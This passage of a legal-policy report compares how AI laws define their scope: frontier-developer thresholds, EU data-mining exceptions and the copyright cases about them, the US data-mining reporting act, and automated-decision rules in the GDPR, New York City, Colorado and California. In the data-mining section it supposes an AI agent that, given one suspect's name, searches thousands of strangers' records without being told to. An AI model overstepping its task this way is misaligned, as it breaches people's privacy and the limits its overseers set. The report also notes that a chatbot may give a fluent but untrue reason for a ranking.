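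The company could become a large frontier developer without training a new model. If it later put 7×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning into this one, the total would reach 1.1×10^26. If it had already trained a different model above the threshold, it would need a safety framework for that model but not for this one. California makes a small exception for whistleblowers. The employee rules in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, so safety staff at a frontier developer can report a danger from one of its smaller models and keep their protection.

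Another company might have $50 million in yearly revenue and train a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. The EU treats this model much like the first model, though its training compute is 20 times the EU threshold. In the three states, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report with facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

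A frontier developer that is not classed as large need not write a safety framework or publish its risk assessments. In California and New York, the fines for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers, so the smaller developer's duty to report incidents is weakly enforced.

Under the federal draft, whether the company is covered depends on its finances. The revenue test counts three years, so a company that earned $50 million last year and had any revenue in the two years before would pass. If it had also spent $1 billion on AI, it would need a framework and a yearly audit. Under New York's original text, it would almost certainly have counted as a large developer, since 2×10^26 operations cost well over $100 million at 2024 prices.

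The revenue test is meant to spare small firms. In SB 53's findings, the legislature aims to track the most advanced systems without burdening companies behind the frontier, and acknowledges that those companies may later pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation. But the second company is at the frontier. It has little revenue because it has sold little, and whoever paid for the training run could presumably pay for a safety plan. Spending is a better measure for a company like this, and the federal draft improves on the state laws by using it, although it still requires some revenue.

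### Defining the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base coverage on a company's spending instead of its models. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Either company in the examples could be covered if its budget were large enough, whatever the size of its latest model.

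Part of their case is that compute is hard to count. A statute has to settle whether the total includes:

- the computing that generated synthetic training data, meaning data written by another model
- runs that crashed and restarted from an earlier point
- experiments that added nothing to the model's abilities
- learning that continues after release

SB 53 resolves some questions of this kind, such as whether to count reinforcement learning (it does), but it does not mention synthetic data or failed runs. States that use the same wording could settle these points differently, so a model could be "frontier" in one state but not in another.

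The line between an old model and a new one is also unclear, because developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it interprets that term. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require regular reports on all of a company's models, plus a report before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. This avoids defining a model, but someone must still judge which decisions are major.

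The best argument for writing rules for developers is that rules about one model at a time would miss dangers that no single model contains. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. A saboteur might join the staff. Or a company might own a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with plenty of it, and the two could be dangerous together even though neither is alone.

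The choice between writing rules for models and writing rules for their developers has been compared with how American law treats drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one by one, because a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. They regulate banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. The comparison with banks fits a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer monitors it and can change it at any time. It fits less well when a company publishes its model weights for anyone to download, because the developer then loses control of the copies, which makes the model more like a pill.

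One objection is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already look through such arrangements in corporate, labour and banking law, and that with so few frontier companies a bad-faith split would be obvious. This seems right, and the state laws already count affiliates' revenue together.

The harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from companies that spend far below any limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they do not have a very good answer for those models. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules because new dangers will tend to appear there first. Spending, like compute, is a proxy for danger and can stop tracking it for the same reason. But Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a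 company test to need updating less often, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models.

In practice the two approaches have partly merged. SB 53 uses a model to decide which companies it covers, but the framework it requires from large developers extends to internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models. Nearly three months before California enacted SB 53, Ball and Ramakrishnan described a hybrid of this kind as a possible step towards a full company test. They also mention triggers that a company could meet in either of two ways. A law that covered any company with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or with more than $1 billion in yearly AI spending would put the second example in the top tier at once, and the first if its budget were large enough. Such a law would cover more companies and cause some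 arguments over accounting.

### How other countries bring models into scope

Few legislatures have chosen either route. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. They used California's compute threshold of 10^26 to identify frontier developers. France and Canada were borderline cases because each has a well-known developer (Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada) whose models fall below the threshold on estimated compute.

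As of July 2026, sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of all the provisions recorded were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where they have little legal effect.

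Where no rules are written for frontier models or their developers, older legal definitions come to cover them. Four in five of the bodies responsible had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Incident reports go through channels that governments built for other purposes, so the duty to report tends to fall on businesses those regimes already covered, such as platforms or firms that deploy AI, and seldom on the developer. Prohibitions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement usually begins only after harm occurs. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The percentages are rough because the tally gives minor and central clauses equal weight, but the weighting doesn't affect the finding that no binding evaluation duty exists outside the EU.

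Schwab and colleagues discuss the writer Anton Leicht, who thinks these governments should concentrate on how people deploy models because they cannot realistically constrain American laboratories. On that view, the pattern is a sensible division of labour. Schwab and colleagues reply that countries can close many of the gaps without waiting for international agreement, and note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on providers.

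Much depends on whether European rules change the models that other countries receive. A developer can sell one model worldwide and supply the full paperwork only in Europe, which would leave other countries with little benefit. However, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and a developer that signed the code would find it expensive to keep a less safe version for other countries.

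## Data-mining exceptions applied to model training

Copyright law affects a frontier model earlier than almost any other law, while the developer is still gathering text. Training requires copies of that text, which a crawler (a program that visits web pages automatically) downloads and the developer then stores, cleans and runs through the model. Copyright owners can generally forbid copying, so a developer who trains in Europe needs either a licence for each work or an exception in the law. Developers rely on an exception in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), a copyright law that does not mention artificial intelligence.

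### What the directive permits

The directive defines text and data mining broadly, as the use of any automated technique to analyse digital material and so generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. It makes two exceptions to copyright for this activity.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as libraries, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners cannot refuse, and contracts that forbid the mining have no effect. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including profit, but owners can opt out by reserving their rights. For works on the open web, they are supposed to do this in a machine-readable form. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should not visit.

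The drafters were thinking mainly of researchers. An introductory recital singled out the research community as a beneficiary of mining, and the Commission's original proposal of 2016 contained only the research exception. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, a guide for lawyers, gives the example of linguists who analyse large bodies of text. Article 4 was added later in the negotiations, and its opt-out was a last-stage concession to copyright owners, according to Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in EU*. Negotiators settled the text on 13 February 2019, the day before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable paragraphs.

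Still, the drafters expected companies to mine data, and another recital mentions the development of new applications or technologies. They probably did not expect a product that would write articles and songs. A linguist who counts verbs in a million newspapers produces a table, which does not replace the newspapers for readers. A language model also extracts patterns from the newspapers, so the wording of the definition fits it fairly well, but its output may compete with the works it learned from.

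Before ChatGPT came out, Margoni and Kretschmer (2022) criticised the EU's definition of text and data mining in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*. They thought the definition was so broad that it made all data-driven AI development depend on a copyright exception, and that extracting information from a work should not need one.

### LAION: building a dataset

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to images, each with a caption. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. To make the list, LAION downloaded the images and used software to check whether each caption matched its image. One image belonged to the photographer Robert Kneschke and came from a stock agency whose website terms banned automated downloading. Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg.

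The Hamburg Regional Court rejected the claim in September 2024. It treated comparing an image with its caption as mining because the comparison is a search for correlations. It applied the research exception because LAION released the dataset for free. The court did not rule on Article 4, as the law firm REVERA notes, but it suggested that a ban written in ordinary sentences might count as machine-readable because AI can now read them.

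In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal and found that both exceptions covered LAION. It also held that the agency's ban did not count as an opt-out, because Kneschke had not shown that software could recognise and follow it in 2021, when LAION made its copies. On this reasoning, whether a ban counts as an opt-out depends on the technology available when the copies are made, so the same wording could be valid for copies made today. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

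The case was only about the copies that LAION made to assemble the dataset, so the ruling protects only the first stage of a frontier developer's work.

### GEMA v OpenAI: lyrics inside a model

The Munich Regional Court considered the later stages in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA had found that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs in response to simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos". The case covered nine songs, and GEMA largely won in November 2025.

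GEMA had no access to the training data, but according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the judges were convinced that the model had memorised the songs because the chatbot's answers matched the original lyrics. OpenAI replied that the model only strings together likely words. The court rejected this argument, and Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the memorised words were often close to 100%. The court concluded that the weights contained copies of the lyrics.

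OpenAI relied on the data-mining exception. The court held that the exception covered collecting web pages and converting them into machine-readable text, since that work prepares an analysis, but not the lyrics that stayed in the weights afterwards, because storing a song does not help to analyse anything. OpenAI wanted a reading friendlier to innovation, which the court held was "prohibited in view of the clear wording".

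Commentators disagree about how much training the judgment leaves lawful. Meese reads it as excluding the training phase from the exception. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), by the copyright specialist Paul Keller, reads it as allowing training that does not lead to memorisation. Keller quotes a passage in which the court says that training falls outside the exception if the best available technology cannot prevent memorisation. That condition supports Keller's reading, but the two readings may differ little in practice, because large models tend to memorise some of their training data and Keller doubts that developers could prove otherwise to a court's satisfaction. Keller also wants a minimum threshold, since some of GEMA's evidence was a fragment of about fifteen words.

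A duty to prevent memorisation has some safety value, because a model that memorises lyrics may also memorise medical records or passwords. However, the duty is a by-product of a royalty dispute, and only copyright owners can enforce it.

The exception's wording was less clear than the Munich judges thought, since lawyers disagree widely about it. But some experts share the court's view of the exception's purpose. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* cites a Danish government expert group, which noted that the exceptions were not designed for large-scale, irreversible memorisation in neural networks.

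OpenAI's appeal against the judgment is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court also ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, in a dispute over six songs. That judgment is not final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de.

### Like Company v Google: the EU Court

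Only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the directive means for every member state. The Munich court saw no need to ask it, but a Hungarian court did, in a case involving Like Company, which runs a news site about Lake Balaton. In 2023 the site reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, it described a pool 25 metres long and the worries of local critics, neither of which was in the article, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Like Company sued over such answers and over the training of Gemini.

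On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, recommended that the Court decline to answer the questions about training (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). There is no indication that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The right that Like Company relies on also protects press publishers only against online use, and training is not an online use.

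Szpunar gives a provisional view on training anyway. He accepts that training involves copying protected works, but argues from the definition's text, context and purpose that the mining exception generally permits it. He finds that this result is not changed by the general limits on copyright exceptions, which allow exceptions only in special cases and only if they do not unreasonably harm owners.

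Permission would still depend on two conditions in Article 4, which *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out. The developer must have lawful access, so it may not take books from obvious pirate libraries or bypass paywalls. It must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, as well as Google's separate setting for websites that want to stay out of Gemini's training. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

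The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). If they follow Szpunar's main advice, they will rule on chatbot answers and leave training for another case. That would be in line with the caution Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, because they considered the reference problematic. It would also leave developers and copyright owners with conflicting signals from Munich and Luxembourg on a seven-year-old definition.

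### How the opt-out became an AI Act duty

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must use state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the 2019 directive. This duty makes sense only if Article 4 applies to training, and the Hamburg Regional Court cited it as a sign that legislators thought so. A later law is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2019, but this one is good evidence that the EU has since accepted the wider meaning of data mining without amending the definition.

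The cross-reference also changed who can enforce the rules. Under the directive, an owner must discover the copying and sue, whereas the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a provider and fine it. According to a recital, the duty applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever the training took place. Copyright law alone could not easily reach training abroad, because it generally governs only copying within a country's borders. Providers of open-source models must also comply, though the Act excuses them from some paperwork.

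Copyright owners and developers still lack an agreed way to express an opt-out. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a response to a Commission consultation, criticizes developers for disregarding existing tools such as robots.txt and proposes a standard and an EU registry. Wham's *Copyright & AI* (2026), from the technology industry, opposes opt-out mechanisms imposed by the Commission and prefers international standards. Either approach would be an improvement, because a careful developer and a careful publisher may now disagree in good faith about whether a page is available for training.

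### What overseers learn about training data

Article 53 also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the most heavily crawled web domains, and state whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models. Szpunar describes this summary as a way for owners to check whether developers have respected their opt-outs.

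Safety researchers can also use the training-data summaries under Article 53. The LAION-5B dataset, which anyone could inspect, shows why training data matters. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that its links led to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and later published a cleaned version. An Article 53 summary would not have revealed those images, since it names datasets without describing each item. But once the problem came to light, the public could have used the summaries to see which models had trained on LAION-5B.

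The summary is much less useful for dangers such as biological weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that small models trained without text on dangerous biology resisted extensive later attempts to teach them the subject. A regulator would therefore want to know whether a developer removed such text and how well the filter worked. The template asks for general information on removing illegal content, which doesn't cover legal material such as a virology paper in a scientific journal.

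More useful information comes from another part of Article 53, which requires developers to keep technical documentation on where the data came from and how they selected it. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask to see this documentation. The requirement was written for AI models and does not come from copyright law.

The opt-out removes text for reasons unrelated to danger. A newspaper may reserve its rights while an open-access journal leaves its virology papers free to mine. Margoni and Kretschmer warned that the rules might make models worse by encouraging European developers to train on older, biased data that is cheap to use, or to import models trained abroad on data that nobody has checked. Developers disclose so little that it is hard to tell whether this has happened. One reason is probably that publishing more detail gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit.

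xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed in 2025 how separable the two subjects are. It signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice and declined the copyright chapter, which it called overreach. Szpunar makes a similar point from the other side, writing that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's implications.

### Wording in Japan and Singapore

The wording of Japan's and Singapore's exceptions fits training more closely. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work in any necessary way if their purpose is not to enjoy, or let others enjoy, the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. The article lists data analysis as one example. Copyright owners cannot opt out, but the exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm them. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has said that a developer who trains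 a model to reproduce particular works has an enjoyment purpose, and so falls outside the exception.

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits "computational data analysis". The term includes using a work as an example to improve how a computer program handles that type of information, and the statute gives the example of using images to train a program to recognise images. Copyright owners cannot opt out or override the exception by contract, but the user must have lawful access to the work.

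A Singaporean court would not have to debate whether training counts as analysis, as the Munich judges did, because the statute names training explicitly. The Japanese exception also handles a case like GEMA's more directly, because it depends on the developer's purpose. Neither law would settle every dispute, since a model may memorise songs without its developer intending it, and Singapore's illustration involves a program that recognises images, while the controversial programs generate them.

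Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, sees a trade-off between easier access to data and the income of its owners. Biga considers the EU's opt-out a balanced choice that gives up some economic growth, and notes that copyright can still protect owners against a model's outputs. The more permissive laws give up little safety, because the opt-out was never meant to reduce danger. Their weakness is that they give regulators no information. Europe's requirement for a training summary is separate from the opt-out, so Japan or Singapore could adopt one without changing their copyright exceptions.

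### An American duty to report data mining

The United States has no data-mining exception, so its courts judge training under the general doctrine of fair use. Congress has defined "data mining", but in a law about surveillance, the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007. Four years earlier, it had cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal records for terrorists. The 2007 Act requires federal agencies that mine data to report to Congress every year on the technology and data sources they use, how well the method works and how it affects privacy. Agencies can put sensitive details in an annex that only certain committees see.

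The Act covers programmes that run pattern-based searches or other analyses of electronic databases, if they meet these conditions:

- An agency, or someone acting for it, is looking for "a predictive pattern or anomaly indicative of terrorist or criminal activity".
- The search does not start from a particular person or group.
- Its purpose is not solely to detect fraud, waste or abuse in government programmes, or to protect government computers.

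"Databases" here excludes news and information that anyone can get for free. The definition doesn't specify a technique, and "other analyses" is broad enough to include those done by a language model. Whether an agency must report using one depends on the task.

| An agency uses a language model to | Report required? |
|---|---|
| Draft memos or summarise its own policies | No, since it is not looking for crime |
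| Summarise the emails of a named suspect | No, since the search starts from a person |
| Read millions of private travel records and flag suspicious journeys | Yes |
| Look for signs of planned attacks in free public posts | Probably not, since the information is public |
| Check benefit claims for fraud only | No, since fraud detection is exempt |

AI agents make it harder to distinguish a search about a known person from a search for a pattern. Suppose an investigator gives an agent one suspect's name and the agent, without being told to, searches thousands of strangers' records for similar behaviour. Because the Act defines data mining as a "program", the agency could argue that it never set one up. Congress wanted to know about this kind of search, so the better reading is that an agency which regularly lets its AI agents work this way should report it. But the agency makes that judgment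 itself, and the Act sets no penalty for getting it wrong.

The exclusion of public information is also outdated. In 2007, drawing conclusions from millions of posts took many analysts. A language model can read them all, combine them and infer things about people that no single post reveals.

When the reporting duty applies, it is useful because the agency must explain why it thinks a pattern indicates crime. That is difficult if the pattern came from a language model, and the attempt may expose a weak system. But agencies report only once a year, usually on searches already under way, and they need not cover the model's own safety, such as whether it resists manipulation or stays within its instructions. If two agencies gave the same model access to the same private records, only the one looking for unknown criminals would have to report to Congress.

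## Automated-decision rules applied to language models

Like the American data-mining statute, rules on automated decisions depend on what someone does with a computer. They cover the use of machines to make or strongly shape decisions about a person, such as whether to offer a loan. A general-purpose model falls under them only when someone uses it for such decisions.

Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 job applications into a chatbot, asks it to rank them, and interviews the top ten applicants. Although the employer never bought hiring software and the chatbot's developer never sold any, the chatbot has in effect rejected the other 190 applicants, because the recruiter didn't read their applications.

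### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European rule predates language models by decades. A French law of 1978 barred decisions based solely on a computer's profile of someone's personality, and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted a similar rule. The directive gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. When it explained the draft in 1992, the European Commission worried that people would trust a computer's answer too much because it looked objective. The Commission was thinking of expert systems, which apply rules written by hand, but the concern applies at least as well to chatbots.

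Article 22 of the GDPR replaced this provision. It applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

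Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision is still based "solely" on automated processing if an employer merely has someone click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must actually consider the relevant information. "Similarly significant" covers serious effects that leave a person's legal rights unchanged, such as being rejected for a job. The GDPR's recitals mention online recruiting without human intervention.

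### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency outlined its method but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

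The EU Court of Justice rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company breaks it even if nobody complains.

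According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, it is less clear that a score can count as a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The same score could therefore fall outside Article 22 if lenders gave it less weight. This makes the law harder to predict, but it also makes the definition depend on how people use a tool, which is useful for chatbots because they have so many uses.

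Under this ruling, the recruiter's 190 rejections are very probably automated decisions because no human considered those applications, however carefully the recruiter read the top ten. If the recruiter had read all 200 and sometimes departed from the ranking, Article 22 would probably not apply.

Responsibility is harder to assign. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, points out that the judgment extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score. A recruitment platform that ran applications through a language model and sold the scores would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. The model's developer usually would not, because when an employer pays for a business version of a chatbot, the developer normally processes the applications on the employer's instructions. The employer is then answerable for both the ranking and the rejection.

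If the rules on automated decisions apply to an employer that ranks job applicants with a chatbot, the employer would have trouble explaining the rankings. In a 2025 case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, the EU Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A credit agency can list its factors and weights if a court orders it to. Nobody can do this reliably for a large language model, and if a recruiter asks the chatbot why it ranked someone 140th, it will give a fluent answer that may not be the real reason.

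### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the new wording for Article 22. This wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only in the same three situations as before. A company could rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision.

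EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the amendment would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The form matters somewhat because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. The change to the necessity test probably matters more. Currently, an employer could face the objection that automated ranking was unnecessary because staff could have read 200 applications. The amendment would remove that objection.

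The member states resisted part of this. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition and moved the looser reading of necessity to a recital, which guides interpretation but has less force than an article. It also dropped a proposed article about AI, partly because several governments thought a technology-specific article would contradict the GDPR's technology neutrality.

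The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that it includes an AI article, which lets companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two must then agree. Until they do, Article 22 applies as the legislature wrote it in 2016.

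### New York City's hiring law

American rules developed separately, mostly at the state and local level. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions on hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must notify candidates, have an independent auditor test whether its results differ by sex or ethnic group, and publish a summary of the audit.

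The city's consumer protection department then had to explain "substantially assist". Under its 2023 rules, a tool does so only if the employer:

- relies on the output alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

This let employers judge for themselves whether the rule covered them, and made it easy to avoid. An employer that says it weighs a score equally with an interview is exempt, and outsiders cannot check the claim. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports looked at 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others presumably used no such tool, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

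If the job is in New York City, the law covers the recruiter's use of the chatbot because the ranking alone eliminated 190 people. The law places no duties on the chatbot's developer, but the employer would need an audit of a tool that wasn't designed for hiring and whose results may change with the wording of the request.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 205, went much further. It regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. Chatbots were generally exempt unless they were a substantial factor in such a decision. The Act would therefore have covered the recruiter even if they had read all 200 applications. Developers and users of these systems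 had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users had to assess each system's impact.

The Act never took effect. Technology companies warned that its costs would drive them out of the state, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the replacement law as the result of several years of negotiation with groups that wanted more regulation. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out SB 205 as excessive regulation, and the Justice Department later joined a constitutional challenge brought by xAI (Holland & Knight, 2026). A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement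 less than three weeks later.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) from January 2027. The law's basic definition of ADMT does not require AI, although the law is known as a narrower one. It covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The legislature exempted spreadsheets by name, unless they use machine learning, in response to the old complaint that such definitions cover them.

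The main duties are narrower in scope, applying only when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means it must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome. The law lists ranking as one way an output can do this. It no longer includes a duty to prevent discrimination, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Employers must instead tell applicants that they use such technology, explain its role within 30 days of a rejection, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

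For the recruiter, the outcome depends on an exemption for general chatbots. It has two conditions:

- Nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or "intended" the chatbot for use in a consequential decision.
- An acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in one.

The recruiter intended to use the ranking to choose whom to interview, so read literally, the exemption does not apply. But that reading would leave the exemption with almost no use, because a chatbot rarely ends up in a hiring decision unless somebody intended it to. A lawyer for the employer could therefore argue that only the intentions of those who supply or set up the chatbot count. Oddly, the applicants would then lose their right to an explanation because the recruiter broke the chatbot's terms of use.

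The literal reading seems better, and the attorney general can settle the question by rule. The policy condition also limits the exemption. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy, for example, barred automating employment decisions without human review, but Colorado's exemption requires a complete ban.

The developer of the chatbot must give employers documentation only if it marketed, configured or sold the product to influence employment decisions. It is liable for discrimination under the Act only when a customer used the product as the developer intended. A company that builds a hiring product on a frontier model would have these duties, and so might the model's developer if it had agreed to supply a component for that purpose.

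### California's rules

California's privacy regulator followed the same path while drafting a single regulation. Its November 2024 draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor. Businesses objected to the cost, Governor Gavin Newsom warned of unintended consequences, and in May 2025 the regulator removed the phrase. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. The duties for using this technology begin in January 2027 and include telling people beforehand and, in many cases, letting them opt out.

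The definition of human involvement requires someone to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter does not meet this definition for the 190 unread applications. A recruiter who read them all and agreed with the entire ranking would meet it, even if the ranking had shaped their opinion of each candidate.

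California's Civil Rights Council uses a wider definition in its job discrimination rules, which took effect in October 2025. That definition covers systems that "facilitate" a human decision. A rejected applicant might therefore have no right under the privacy rules to be told about the chatbot, but still be able to rely on its ranking in a discrimination claim.

| Law | Recruiter reads only the top ten | Recruiter reads all 200 and also considers the ranking | Duties on the chatbot's developer |
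|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Probably not covered | Usually none |
| New York City | Covered | Covered only if the ranking outweighs every other criterion or overrules them | None |
| Colorado 2024 (never in effect) | Covered | Covered | Reasonable care over intended uses |
| Colorado 2026 | Covered, unless the chatbot exemption applies | Covered if the ranking affects the outcome, with the same proviso | Only if it offers the chatbot for such decisions |
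| California privacy rules | Covered | Not covered | Only if it offers the chatbot for such decisions |

All five laws can apply to a decision made with a general-purpose model, even though they don't mention language models. But they mostly cannot place duties on the company that trained the model. That seems reasonable for hiring, since the recruiter chose to use a chatbot and the developer may not know about it. It is less reasonable if the model has a flaw that affects thousands of employers at once. Each employer would see only its own rejections, and only New York's audit checks for a pattern across groups before anyone loses a job.

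### A broad definition used to block regulation

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives used a similar definition for the opposite purpose. Its budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems," as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *U.S. House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee Proposes Ban*.

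The bill's definition of an automated decision system closely follows New York City's, down to the list of techniques and the phrase "simplified output". The main difference is that the city limited its definition to hiring and promotion, while the bill covered any output used "to materially influence or replace human decision making". The limit protects businesses from overly broad duties under the city's law. Because the bill instead cancels duties, dropping the limit extended its ban to subjects that have little to do with AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* argues that the term came to mean "any meaningful use of a computer". Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) points out that the definition would include practically every content moderation system, and so would endanger the child-safety laws that many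 of the bill's supporters favoured.

These readings are slightly too broad, because the bill had exceptions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists them as measures that promote innovation, federal laws, generally applicable laws, and certain criminal provisions. A state could have kept applying its ordinary discrimination law to an employer that used a chatbot, but Colorado could not have enforced its 2024 Act, which applied only to AI.

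A different term, "artificial intelligence model", threatened frontier safety laws. According to the *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, the bill defined this as a software component that implements AI and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs. The wording is almost identical to a definition in President Biden's revoked executive order on AI.

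No state had a frontier safety law when the House voted, but the ban would have applied to later laws too. It would have blocked California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws specifically regulate AI models, which makes them useful but also means they are not generally applicable, and their penalties are civil, so the criminal exception would not have saved them. SB 53's whistleblower protection might have had a better chance, since it regulates how employers treat their staff, but it applies only to frontier developers.

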